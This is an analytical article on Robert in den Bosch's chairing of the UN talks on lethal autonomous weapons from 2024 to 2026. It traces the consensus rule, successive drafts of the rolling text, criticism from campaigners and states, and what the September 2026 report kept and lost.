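# Robert in den Bosch's chairing of the UN talks on autonomous weapons: praise, criticism and his replies

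## The chair, his mandate and the consensus rule

Robert in den Bosch is the Netherlands' ambassador for disarmament in Geneva. From 2024 to 2026 he also chaired the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems, a United Nations forum in which states discuss what rules, if any, should govern weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. The group adopted a report in September 2026, but in November a conference of the same states failed to agree on opening treaty negotiations. Much of what campaigners, humanitarian organisations and governments wrote throughout his chairmanship concerns the rules he worked under.

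### The convention and the weapons

The GGE belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty banning or restricting weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. In a 2025 briefing to UN member states in New York, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, in den Bosch counted 128 "High Contracting Parties", the formal name for states that have joined. He stressed that they include all the major military powers, which is not true of some other weapons treaties.

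The treaty itself contains general provisions, and its bans are in five attached protocols. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, these cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them, so that protocol looks like the obvious precedent for autonomous weapons. However, the parallel has weakened. In June 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely tied to the laws of war, wrote that autonomous weapons "are already a reality".

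The same paper, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), describes autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Diplomats in Geneva use a similar formula, "identify, select and engage". A person switches the weapon on, and its sensors and software then determine what it hits and when. States have never fully agreed on which weapons belong in the category. In den Bosch told his New York audience that they disagreed over whether to include defensive systems already in service, what part a human operator must play, and whether a weapon has to be lethal to count.

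Article 8 of the treaty, reprinted in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), gives states two ways to add a protocol. They can take up a proposal at a review conference, which they hold every five years. Or any party can send a proposal to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the others for their views and must call a special conference if a majority wants one. An adopted protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and each state decides for itself whether to join.

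Under the consensus rule, a text passes only if no party objects, which, as Human Rights Watch (2021) put it, "allows a single country to block a proposal". The word "consensus" does not appear in the treaty's articles, but the parties follow the rule as a practice and write it into the mandates they give to groups like the GGE. A state that dislikes a planned protocol can therefore stay out of it or stop everyone else from negotiating it inside the CCW.

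The majority route in Article 8 is a partial way around this. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, put the threshold at 65 parties and counted 66 among the states that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of in den Bosch's draft. But a state ready to negotiate may still not want to force a conference on Russia or the United States, and a majority can only convene the conference. The states attending would then have to adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention".

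In den Bosch defended the consensus rule in New York, saying he would rather take extra time to reach "a future-proof consensus with everybody on board" than accept a quick fix with little support among militarily significant states. The argument has some force, because a ban that the main producers of these weapons ignore would protect few people. But joining a protocol is optional, so a military power can take part in the drafting, let the text pass and never join.

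### The mandate of 2023

States had been discussing autonomous weapons for a decade when in den Bosch took over. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, set up the GGE in 2016, and endorsed guiding principles in 2019. The group finished its 2020 work without agreeing on a substantive report, and in 2021 it could not agree on how to record its deliberations.

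At their November 2023 meeting, the parties gave the GGE a new task. The United Nations' *Final report* (2023) of that meeting records that the group was to continue its discussions and "formulate" a set of elements for an instrument. It had to do so by consensus and without prejudging what kind of instrument this would be. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that reports on these meetings, noted at the time that the parties settled this wording while civil society groups were outside the room. In den Bosch called it a "carefully crafted formula", and nearly every phrase in it settles or postpones an argument.

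"Formulate" meant that the group now had to produce text. Under the previous year's mandate, it was to intensify its consideration of proposals and elaborate possible measures, which it could do by talking. The new text was to be "a set of elements", not a treaty, and others would decide later whether to use those elements. The parties also told the group to take account of the CCW's existing protocols, which are binding, and to consider "other possible measures", which need not be binding.

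Consensus was required both to formulate the elements and to adopt the report. A dissatisfied state could therefore object to a paragraph during the drafting and again to the whole document on the last day.

The most important phrase in the mandate was "without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" could be a binding protocol, a political declaration or a technical document on good practice, all of which states had proposed in earlier rounds. The phrase let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as governments that did not, but it also meant the group could not settle whether there should be a treaty, the question that divided them most. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, observed that many participants wanted the instrument to be binding and that expectations of its content varied widely. *Signs of Progress Towards LAWS Regulation* (2024), published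 by GCSP, a Geneva security-policy centre, reported that delegations were already interpreting the mandate differently at the first session in March 2024.

In den Bosch read the mandate narrowly. He said in New York that a legally binding instrument "goes beyond our present mandate". He was right that the wording did not allow the group to negotiate one, but it is less clear whether the group could have recommended negotiations. Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, written for Reaching Critical Will, hoped the group would finish by strongly recommending them. Any such recommendation would have needed consensus, so the treaty's supporters may have lost very little through his narrow reading.

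### What the chair could and could not do

The 2023 decision reserved the chair for the Eastern European Group, one of the regional blocs that share out posts in UN bodies, but it went to the Netherlands, which sits with the Western states. Regional groups sometimes give up their turns. The Non-Aligned Movement had renounced the presidency of the 2023 meeting, and the Eastern European Group later declined the presidency of the 2026 Review Conference. Varella was not surprised that few delegations wanted that post, given how often some states had held up CCW meetings with procedural arguments.

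The group met for ten days a year over three years, in six one-week sessions. When the last session opened on 31 August 2026, in den Bosch warned delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours. At 30 hours a session, the three years come to about 180 hours of formal debate, or less than an hour and a half for each party.

He supplemented this with informal consultations. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted four virtual rounds between March and September 2025, after which delegations still disagreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon and how to ensure human control. He held separate meetings for observers, meaning states outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups. Reaching Critical Will reported on two of these, in *Autonomous weapons GGE Chair holds informal consultation with CCW observers* (2024) and in Acheson's *GGE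 Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). Before the last session he convened the parties five more times, twice in June and three times in August.

An automatic transcript of that opening meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows how much a chair can decide about procedure. In den Bosch skipped the usual round of general statements, chose which paragraphs the group would discuss first, and limited each delegation to three replies of two minutes each, heard only at the end of a morning or afternoon. He had already circulated a draft final report and a separate list of suggested changes, and he said a revised draft would follow midweek. After the March session, he had also published a summary of the discussion, which he described as his own understanding of it.

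Drafting gave him the most influence. The talks centred on the rolling text, an evolving draft of elements for a future instrument. He called it his "best guess" at what the instrument might contain, and he revised it after hearing the parties. Four "Friends of the Chair", delegates from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland, consulted other governments for him. Still, 128 states spent three years arguing over wording that he and his team had proposed, and delegations had to request any changes they wanted.

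In den Bosch's powers as chair also had real limits. The GGE borrows the rules of procedure of the CCW's review conferences. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), an early version of those rules, gives a fair idea of the office. A president directs the discussion and rules on points of order, but any delegate can appeal against a ruling and the conference can overturn it. The president "remains under the authority of the Conference" and takes no part in its decisions, although a colleague from his delegation may do so in his place. The chairs of subsidiary bodies may take part themselves, but this difference hardly matters for the GGE, which works by consensus and so has no vote for its chair to cast. No rule lets the chair declare consensus over a standing objection. Only the parties could decide what came after in den Bosch's mandate.

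Even the rules depended on the parties' goodwill. On 31 August Russia agreed to confirm them only on the understanding that existing limits on non-governmental groups would remain. The Russian delegate warned that the confirmation would be void if such groups politicised the work or accused any state party. In den Bosch took note, promised a "substantial technical debate", and moved to the next item. He could have contested the condition, but with a week left, a dispute over procedure might have used up the time he needed for the report.

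### Two deadlines in one year

There were two 2026 deadlines for autonomous weapons, set by different people for different things, though people often write of "the 2026 deadline" as if there were only one.

On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed to world leaders to negotiate a binding instrument and, as UN News (2023) reported, "to conclude such negotiations by 2026". They had no power to impose this on the CCW. Six weeks later, the CCW's parties set no date for a treaty in the GGE's mandate. They asked the group to report to the Seventh Review Conference, due in 2026, and to finish its work "preferably before the end of 2025".

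In den Bosch himself has mixed up the GGE's mandate with the 2023 appeal by Guterres and the ICRC's president. He said in New York that the two leaders wanted a binding instrument preferably before the end of 2025, but their appeal had named 2026. The earlier date and the word "preferably" come from the mandate.

The group missed its preferred date but met the firm one. It adopted its report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026), ten weeks before the Review Conference opened. Negotiations had not even begun when the treaty deadline passed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked them in November and that the talks will continue until 2028.

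In den Bosch had already told Reuters in March 2026 that states would realistically miss Guterres's deadline, and that the deadline was outside the Geneva talks' remit anyway (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). He told delegates their task was "Nothing less, but also nothing more." It would be odd to hold him to a deadline he was not given the means to meet. It is fairer to ask whether the text he delivered made negotiations easier or harder to start.

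### The critics and their targets

Stop Killer Robots is the most insistent of the outside groups. It counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and wants them to negotiate one within a year. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the GGE's text does not contain. Human Rights Watch also argues for a treaty and has long attacked the consensus rule. The ICRC wants a new protocol too, but it takes part in the talks as an expert observer. Reaching Critical Will follows the sessions closely and is often the best public source on who objected to what.

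Governments divide roughly by whether they want new law. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the rolling text. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to the campaign, put the number above 70 by the time the GGE finished. Russia and the United States, among others, oppose any new binding instrument and hold that existing international humanitarian law, the rules on how wars are fought, is enough.

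These critics variously blame the chair, the rules and particular states. The complaints about the rules and the states predate in den Bosch's tenure. When the 2021 Review Conference failed to open negotiations, Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible, and within days it also criticised the consensus rule that had let them block negotiations. In den Bosch took the chair more than two years later, so the same complaints about the years 2024 to 2026 concern conditions he inherited.

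Compliments made in the room are also weak evidence of how well in den Bosch did, because diplomats are polite to whoever is presiding. At the final session, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, thanked him for "dedicated and strong leadership". Minutes later the Russian delegate said he was very pleased to see in den Bosch in the chair, before setting out conditions for confirming the rules.

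A complaint applies to the chair himself when it concerns something he controlled, such as the wording of a draft, the order of debate or the use of the informal meetings. Complaints about drafting are the hardest to judge, because a weak sentence may have been his own choice or a concession one government demanded in exchange for not blocking the rest. Readers can tell which by comparing successive versions of the text.

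## The draft text he wrote, 2024 to mid-2026

The rolling text grew out of a questionnaire. In *GGE LAWS Briefing UN Disarmament Commission*, In den Bosch said he sent governments guiding questions before the March 2024 session and then put summaries of their answers on the screen for the group to discuss. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) After four online consultations in May and June, he produced a first draft, dated 26 July 2024.

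The United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024), which he wrote after the August session, presents the draft as an attempt to combine "a broad variety of proposals and positions". He put it forward on the understanding that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", so a government could accept a paragraph one year and reopen it the next. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, says the draft contains "useful elements", mostly points that many states had long agreed on. This is faint praise, but the draft was not meant to be novel, and it gave governments a single document to debate.

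In den Bosch revised the draft text repeatedly. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists three rewrites of the opening section within four days in August 2024. He issued further full versions in November 2024, May 2025, December 2025 and June 2026, and reworked individual sections during the sessions.

### The five boxes

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, drew the most detailed criticism of any version. It had five numbered parts, called boxes.

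Box I described the weapons by applying the usual "identify, select and engage" formula to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology. In den Bosch called this a "characterization", not a definition, and left room to exclude certain systems later. Box II restated existing law, namely that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies fully to these weapons and that its duties fall on states and people, not on machines.

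Box III was the core of the text. It followed what diplomats call a two-tier approach, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. For example, states could not use weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or weapons whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. For the others, the text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to secure it. These included limits on target types, the duration and area of an operation and the number of attacks, along with a way to deactivate the weapon in time.

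Box IV covered precautions throughout a weapon's life, such as legal reviews, realistic testing, training, and measures against biased data and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily). Box V covered accountability, including a human chain of command and the investigation of incidents.

Some of the wording had changed a good deal since the first draft.

| Subject | July 2024 | December 2025 |
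|---|---|---|
| Functions that make a weapon autonomous | Select and engage | Identify, select and engage |
| Weapons without appropriate control or human judgement | Prohibited | No separate ban; human judgement and control "is needed" to comply with the law |
| Predictability | Effects "must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" | States "should" ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control effects |
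| Limits on targets, duration and area | States "must" set them | States "should" set them |
| Legal reviews and testing | "Should" | "Should" |

Most of these changes favoured governments that wanted fewer new rules. According to the United Nations summary, a few delegations wanted the predictability language removed in August 2024 because those notions are "not intrinsic to IHL", and some saw no need for any new prohibitions. The later drafts look like concessions to those delegations. At least one change went the other way. The first draft referred to "control" rather than "human control", and numerous delegations asked for "human" to be added, which it was by December 2025.

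### Who supported the text

Campaigners liked the method from early on. In March 2025, Stop Killer Robots called the draft "useful and concrete progress towards a legally binding instrument", according to a United Nations transcript.

The most important endorsement came six months later, in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). In it, 42 states called the rolling text "a sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate of this GGE in its current form". This was a judgement on in den Bosch's work, because the parties had asked for a set of elements and these states thought he had one ready a year before the report was due. They also considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, which they wanted to come next.

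Of the 42, 39 were parties to the convention. The other three, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand, joined as observers and had no part in the convention's decisions. Brazil later described a version it circulated in November as signed by 42 parties, so three more may have joined by then. The September list included France, Germany and Pakistan but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or the United Kingdom, any one of which could stop the report under the consensus rule.

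Support kept growing after the December revision. Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, reported that over 40 states favoured negotiating on the rolling text when the March 2026 session opened and over 70 when it closed, after a group of African states and others joined. This is better evidence in in den Bosch's favour than delegates' usual thanks, because a government that puts its name to a text commits itself to something. Still, many of these governments wanted a treaty anyway and might have backed any reasonable draft.

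Ireland's comments are more useful for judging him personally. A United Nations transcript shows that on 2 March its delegate credited the group's progress to the rolling text and "the manner you have guided our work", then immediately criticised the wording of Box I.

### The objections of January 2026

In den Bosch presented the December revision to observers in an online meeting on 28 January 2026. According to Acheson, most welcomed it but had a list of complaints, including the return of "identify" to Box I.

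The word matters because a weapon has to perform all three functions to fall within the text. An operator might load the description of a type of armoured vehicle into a drone, which then finds and attacks whatever matches. A government could argue that the human did the identifying, so the drone is not a lethal autonomous weapon system and none of the rules apply. On 2 March, in den Bosch explained that some delegations regarded identification and selection as separate phases of targeting. To guard against the loophole, he had added a sentence under which a weapon counts even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)".

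Some observers thought this was not enough. Human Rights Watch warned in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the term could still narrow the scope, and asked for further work on it. Several governments agreed in March. Panama wanted "and/or" after "identify", while Ireland and Brazil could accept the added sentence if it also covered target profiles and lists of potential targets. Italy, however, insisted on all three functions. In den Bosch was making a concession and trying to limit the damage, and the proposed changes were small. He acknowledged at the same meeting that the critical functions needed more discussion.

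Observers also objected that Box IV framed legal reviews, testing and training as recommendations. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, already requires states that have joined it to review new weapons. Yet Box IV listed reviews among the things states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". In den Bosch told the observers he had reorganised the box to address concerns that it diluted existing obligations, so he may have meant the phrase as a safeguard, but it reads more as if reviews were not a legal obligation. Human Rights Watch wanted the phrase deleted, and Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) repeated the request in March.

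This complaint applies to in den Bosch more directly than the one about "identify", because his first draft already used "should" for legal reviews. He had reason to be cautious, since the United States and other countries never ratified the 1977 protocol, and he could not assume that the instrument would be binding. But Box V of the same text used "must" several times, including for a duty to investigate possible violations, so uncertainty about whether the instrument would be binding does not explain the "should" in Box IV.

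Campaigners saw the lack of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people as the draft's largest gap. Human Rights Watch argued for the ban on the grounds of algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025) had listed the same ban among the issues states would have to address once they negotiated a treaty. Several delegations had raised the demand in August 2024, so In den Bosch knew of it from the start. The closest provision in the December text recommended restricting the weapons' use to "military objects". Read literally, that would discourage any use against people, but its stated purpose was to protect civilians, not soldiers. He could have put a full ban in the draft, but it seems unlikely to have survived. Some governments in the group opposed any new prohibition, so the critics' disagreement is really with them.

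Human Rights Watch also asked for the predictability language to be restored and for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack human control. The July 2024 draft had contained versions of both.

### The cluster munitions clause

One paragraph of Box III led to an exchange about in den Bosch's reasoning. Under its first sentence, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. As an exception, they could keep, acquire or transfer such weapons "solely for the purposes of training and the development of countermeasures", in the minimum quantity necessary, and would have to destroy them once that need had passed.

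Some observers called this a loophole. In den Bosch replied that he had taken the clause from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the 2008 treaty banning weapons that scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Acheson reports that participants answered that the treaty is a legal instrument prohibiting a defined set of weapons, while the rolling text suggested that states could acceptably keep weapons that IHL already prohibits. One participant added that In den Bosch had borrowed only some of the treaty's language and left out its reporting and transparency duties. That participant called the paragraph a partial representation of an imperfect model and wanted it removed.

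In den Bosch was right about where the clause came from, and such an exception is not absurd in itself. A review paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) describes a comprehensive ban that extends to retention, but Article 3 of that treaty lets states keep a limited number of the munitions. Armies need samples of a weapon, including an autonomous one, to learn how to defend against it.

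The critics still had the better argument, and the wording of Article 3 makes it stronger than they put it. Article 3 allows training in detecting, clearing and destroying cluster munitions, whereas In den Bosch's clause simply allowed "training", which could include teaching soldiers to use the prohibited weapon. Article 3 also requires states to report in detail on what they keep and why, and without such reports outsiders cannot check that a stock is the minimum necessary. It is also hard to tell which weapons In den Bosch's exception covers, because an autonomous weapon, unlike a cluster bomb, may be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in a town.

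The participant proposed deleting the whole paragraph, but that would also have removed the instruction not to make or stockpile unlawful systems. A narrower exception with a reporting duty would have addressed most of the criticism. It was fair to direct the complaint at the chair, because he had chosen the model and defended it.

### Meetings behind closed doors

Robert in den Bosch held informal consultations without civil society on the Tuesday and Thursday evenings of the March 2026 session. These mattered to the negotiations, as in his closing remarks he attributed the converging ideas on human involvement, the most disputed part of the text, to the discussion "of yesterday evening and today".

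Nobody seems to have faulted In den Bosch for the exclusion. Varella noted it in one sentence and blamed no one. She was free to complain, because Russia's condition about non-governmental groups, also set in March, applied to their statements and papers in the meeting, and she was writing for her own organisation. In den Bosch had also announced both evenings in open session and consulted observers separately in January, as he did again in June.

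Governments raised more practical concerns. According to a United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, Austria said that informal talks are challenging for some delegations and asked the chair to have them recapped in formal session. Canada wanted advance notice of what the evening meetings would discuss, and Australia wanted them confined to outstanding issues. These requests came from supporters, but Austria's would also have helped the groups not admitted to the informal talks.

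In den Bosch drew a sharper complaint in August 2024, when, after several informal rounds, he showed the full meeting a new characterization of the weapons shortly before the session ended. Several delegations reserved their position because they were seeing it for the first time and did not know where some of the language had come from. Some of them preferred his version from earlier that week, which still covered weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, a phrase meant to stop states from escaping the rules with a token button-press. Others defended the new wording as an attempt at compromise. The criticism was fair and concerned something he controlled, and it is known because he recorded it in his own summary.

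### Pressure to weaken the text

The United States, unlike campaigners, wanted less in the text. During the March debate on Box III, it refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Control concerns whether a person can limit what the weapon does and stop it, while good faith and care concern the person's state of mind. A commander who launched a weapon after honest reflection might therefore meet the proposed standard even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Many delegations rejected the US wording as too weak to protect civilians.

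Varella linked the American position to a dispute a few weeks earlier, when the US defence department pressed the AI company Anthropic to change terms that bar the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The timing suggests a link, but the American objection predates that dispute. In March 2025 South Korea was already backing an American request for the phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer applies to "control".

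Belgium worried that by September such demands would leave the draft "caught up in deleting through consensus spree", with each government striking out whatever it disliked until everyone could accept the remainder. It suggested wording the report so that delegations could support the text as a whole without endorsing every word. Belgium meant the warning for the other delegations, having just told in den Bosch that few chairs could have brought the group so far. It also pointed out that the states seeking strong rules had already made significant concessions.

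Pakistan's delegate recalled that at the end of the 2023 session, before in den Bosch took over, the group sat until one or two in the morning asking delegations whether they could live with each passage, and deleted almost everything. In den Bosch answered that he would "personally see it as a failure" if the group could report only that it had held a good discussion.

In January he had urged delegations to save time by no longer offering new ideas or objections and instead looking for solutions that would advance the text. With two sessions left this was reasonable, but it put more pressure on some participants than on others. Observers who wanted a ban on weapons that target people were asking for something new, and they had no veto. The United States, which had one, proposed new wording five weeks later despite his appeal.

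"We will be overtaken by technological developments," he told Le Poidevin of Reuters in an interview published on 3 March. He added that if the convention's parties could not agree, some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty. This was also a warning to the governments resisting new rules, since they would have no veto over a treaty made outside the CCW.

At the end of that week he told the parties there was time for one more complete revision, "and then I have to get it right, or as right as possible". He circulated the revision on 5 June 2026, this time without the boxes, and in July he put it in the draft of the group's final report.

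## The final report of September 2026

In den Bosch opened the last session on 31 August 2026 by telling delegates that they were now responsible for delivering. According to a United Nations transcript, he asked them to stop restating positions everyone knew and promised not to ask for more than the mandate required. His phrase "nothing less, but also nothing more" meant a set of elements that every party could accept, without a week of argument about a treaty.

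Delegates had the draft report of 7 July, which contained In den Bosch's 5 June text, and a list from 11 August with other wording for contested paragraphs. He stressed that the list was not a revision of the draft, but he organised the debate on Monday and Tuesday around it. This made it easier to look for compromises and harder for the treaty's supporters to defend the July draft unchanged, as they wanted to. The ICRC had just urged governments, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), to keep that draft as a baseline.

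The ICRC's complaint about the July draft concerned in den Bosch's own drafting. Earlier versions had recommended using autonomous weapons only against military objects, which the ICRC wanted to limit to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The June text dropped the restriction. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to its normal route. An autonomous weapon might strike the bus after it has become a protected object again, a mistake that is much less likely with a tank. The ICRC asked for the restriction to be restored and for a ban on weapons that target people, but still considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations.

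### The last three days

Much of what the final report left out was still in the text on Wednesday. Mexico supported the wording on legal reviews that afternoon and welcomed the references to predictability, explainability and traceability, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), a transcript of the session.

On Thursday morning in den Bosch circulated a revised draft and explained his changes, according to another United Nations transcript. He had kept the paragraph on predictability because he knew how much it mattered to many delegations. Others had objected that its terms were not agreed concepts in IHL, so he had tried to clarify the terms instead of removing them.

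However, In den Bosch had deleted former paragraph 34, on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons. An earlier version of it contained the exception for training that observers had attacked in January. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had, so he left the subject to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted this. His dilemma was real, but he did not explain why he could not use "must", which appeared in at least six other paragraphs by Friday.

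Canada and France could accept the draft as it stood, and South Korea was close to accepting it. Switzerland called it the minimum and warned that further deletions would jeopardize the whole package. Brazil considered further dilution untenable. But Russia wanted more changes, and the United States said the text still needed legal work so that any legal principle it stated was accurate for states that had joined different treaties. In den Bosch, a lawyer, agreed that they had to get the law right, but added "pas trop de zèle", roughly "let's not overdo it".

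More deletions followed anyway. In den Bosch moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening, and UNODA (2026) lists no formal session for Friday morning. On Friday afternoon he briefly reconvened the formal meeting, then "stopped the clock" and asked the parties to meet in another room at half past seven. Stopping the clock is a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially staying on the same day. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September.

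The group adopted the report by consensus. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister had announced an agreement by 128 countries, and Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) gave the same figure. The figure counts every party to the convention, but a country that did not object to the text did not necessarily endorse it.

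### What the report kept and lost

After more than a decade of talks, the parties agreed on a characterization of the weapons. They also agreed that complying with the law in armed conflict requires control and human judgment, and they listed some measures to secure both. People remain responsible for what the weapons do and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. The report also contains measures against bias.

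The wording on human control is closer to what the United States wanted than the rolling text was. When delegates discussed the final report, Brazil, Turkey, the United States and the ICRC all used the phrase "control and human judgment", the word order the United States had sought. The transcripts are machine-generated, but they are unlikely to contain the same mistake four times. The United States also compromised, after its objections in March, by accepting the word "control" at all.

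Critics of the December text got one improvement. Turkey's statement on Friday shows that the paragraph on legal reviews had changed from "should" to "must", although each state would apply it according to its own obligations.

The losses were larger.

| Provision | December 2025 | June 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Included | Included | Lost in the final session |
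| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Only a duty to anticipate and control effects | Included | Lost after the draft of 3 September |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Included | Lost in the final session |
| Legal review after major modifications | Included | Included | Lost in the final session |
| Duty not to make or transfer unlawful systems | Included | Included | In den Bosch removed it on 3 September |
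| Restriction to military objects | Included | Absent | In den Bosch's June text omitted it |

The adopted report omits the ban on unpredictable weapons, which had seemed secure. The December text of the GGE on LAWS prohibited using autonomous weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires. In den Bosch kept the ban in his June text, and it became paragraph 32 of the July draft. The ICRC called it essential because it applied the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks to this kind of weapon. In den Bosch did not mention the ban when he listed his main changes on Thursday, so it was probably removed in the last day and a half.

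It is odd for governments that consider existing law sufficient to delete a sentence meant to restate that law. They could answer that the 1977 protocol prohibits attacks whose effects cannot be limited, and that the word "anticipated" adds a further test. The United States and Turkey have not joined that protocol. But changing the word could have resolved that objection.

Dropping the provision on legal reviews after modification may matter more in practice. An army can change how an autonomous weapon recognises targets by updating its software, so a review done before the weapon entered service may soon be out of date. The United States later included the review of modified systems among the subjects the group had lacked time for. Lack of time is not a very convincing explanation for dropping the provision, which had been in the text since at least December.

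Human Rights Watch also noted that the report no longer refers to the weapons' design and development, and that its scope has narrowed from international law as a whole to IHL. The narrower scope would exclude police use, even though the ICRC warned in August that weapons built to target people could end up in law enforcement.

### The understanding on paragraph 25

On Monday delegates had debated paragraph 25, the characterization of autonomous weapons, at length. The first sentence of subparagraph A still counted a weapon as autonomous if a person had only set a range of potential targets or described their characteristics, but the second excluded weapons for which a person had chosen the specific target or group of targets. This exclusion would leave out many "fire-and-forget" missiles, which steer themselves after a soldier aims them at a particular tank.

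Ireland called the second sentence a loophole. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate argued that the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels, the less the operator's original assessment of the target is worth. Ireland supported a Brazilian proposal to address this.

In den Bosch had suggested the phrase "specific group of targets". Colombia, Panama and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that a "specific group" could be a broad category in which the weapon picks out individual targets, whereas "specific targets" are ones that a person has already determined. South Korea suggested that the group could keep the chair's wording and agree on what it meant.

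In den Bosch did much the same on Friday, reading an understanding into the record before the parties adopted the paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript. Under that understanding, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. The exclusion does not apply if the weapon decides which objects in a wider category to attack. An army could not, for example, name "enemy armoured vehicles" as its specific group, send a drone to hunt for them, and claim that the drone was not an autonomous weapon.

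He also explained the words "is capable of". The group had considered definitions based on a system's design purpose or primary function but had not adopted them, so the definition depends on what a system can do. This closes another loophole that Ireland had warned about, in which a government could exclude a drone that attacks on its own by saying that its makers designed it for surveillance or that its autonomous mode was only a backup.

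In den Bosch added that "is capable of" also covers the manner of engagement. He seems to have been answering delegations that wanted "lethal force" in the definition. On his reading, a weapon able to kill falls under the definition even if its user only wants to destroy equipment.

The following week Colombia asked that future work build on both the report and these declarations, and Ireland said that the declarations and the characterization should help negotiators. Colombia did not get the word order it wanted, but the understanding gives it much the same protection. Ireland got a clear answer on design, but the chair did not address its concern about the passage of time.

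No delegation contradicted him when he read out the understanding. It is still weaker than agreed text, because a government that later wants a narrower reading can say it accepted the paragraph but not the chair's explanation. He may have had little choice, since reopening the wording that evening could have lost him the characterization.

Turkey then put its reading of the report on record, saying that the elements created no new legal obligations and that "must" referred only to duties each state already had. It did not accept that these provisions reflected customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It also said that references to control did not require a person to control a weapon directly at every moment. Turkey repeated its view that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. Turkey and Brazil both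 joined the consensus, though Brazil spoke that same week for 47 states that wanted to use the outcome as a basis for negotiations.

### Verdicts at the Preparatory Committee

In den Bosch presented the report on 8 September to the Preparatory Committee for the Review Conference. The transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, contains much praise for him. The United Kingdom commended his exceptional leadership, the United States called his role instrumental, and Russia acknowledged the positive efforts of the chair and his team. Governments that had lost provisions they cared about thanked him as warmly as governments that had wanted them removed, so this customary praise is little help in judging his work, and their comments on the report are more useful.

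Austria was the bluntest about how the text had changed. It said the outcome fell well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had demanded changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. It praised the chair's leadership in the same speech.

Ireland regretted the loss of "important and strong elements" of the chair's 5 June text, including the provisions on predictability, ethics and reviews after modification. This is a better compliment to in den Bosch than the formal thanks, because Ireland judged the report against his draft and found it lacking. Brazil regretted many of the same losses and said that the references to reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version. That is not quite right, because the December text lacked those words and in den Bosch restored them in June after observers asked for them.

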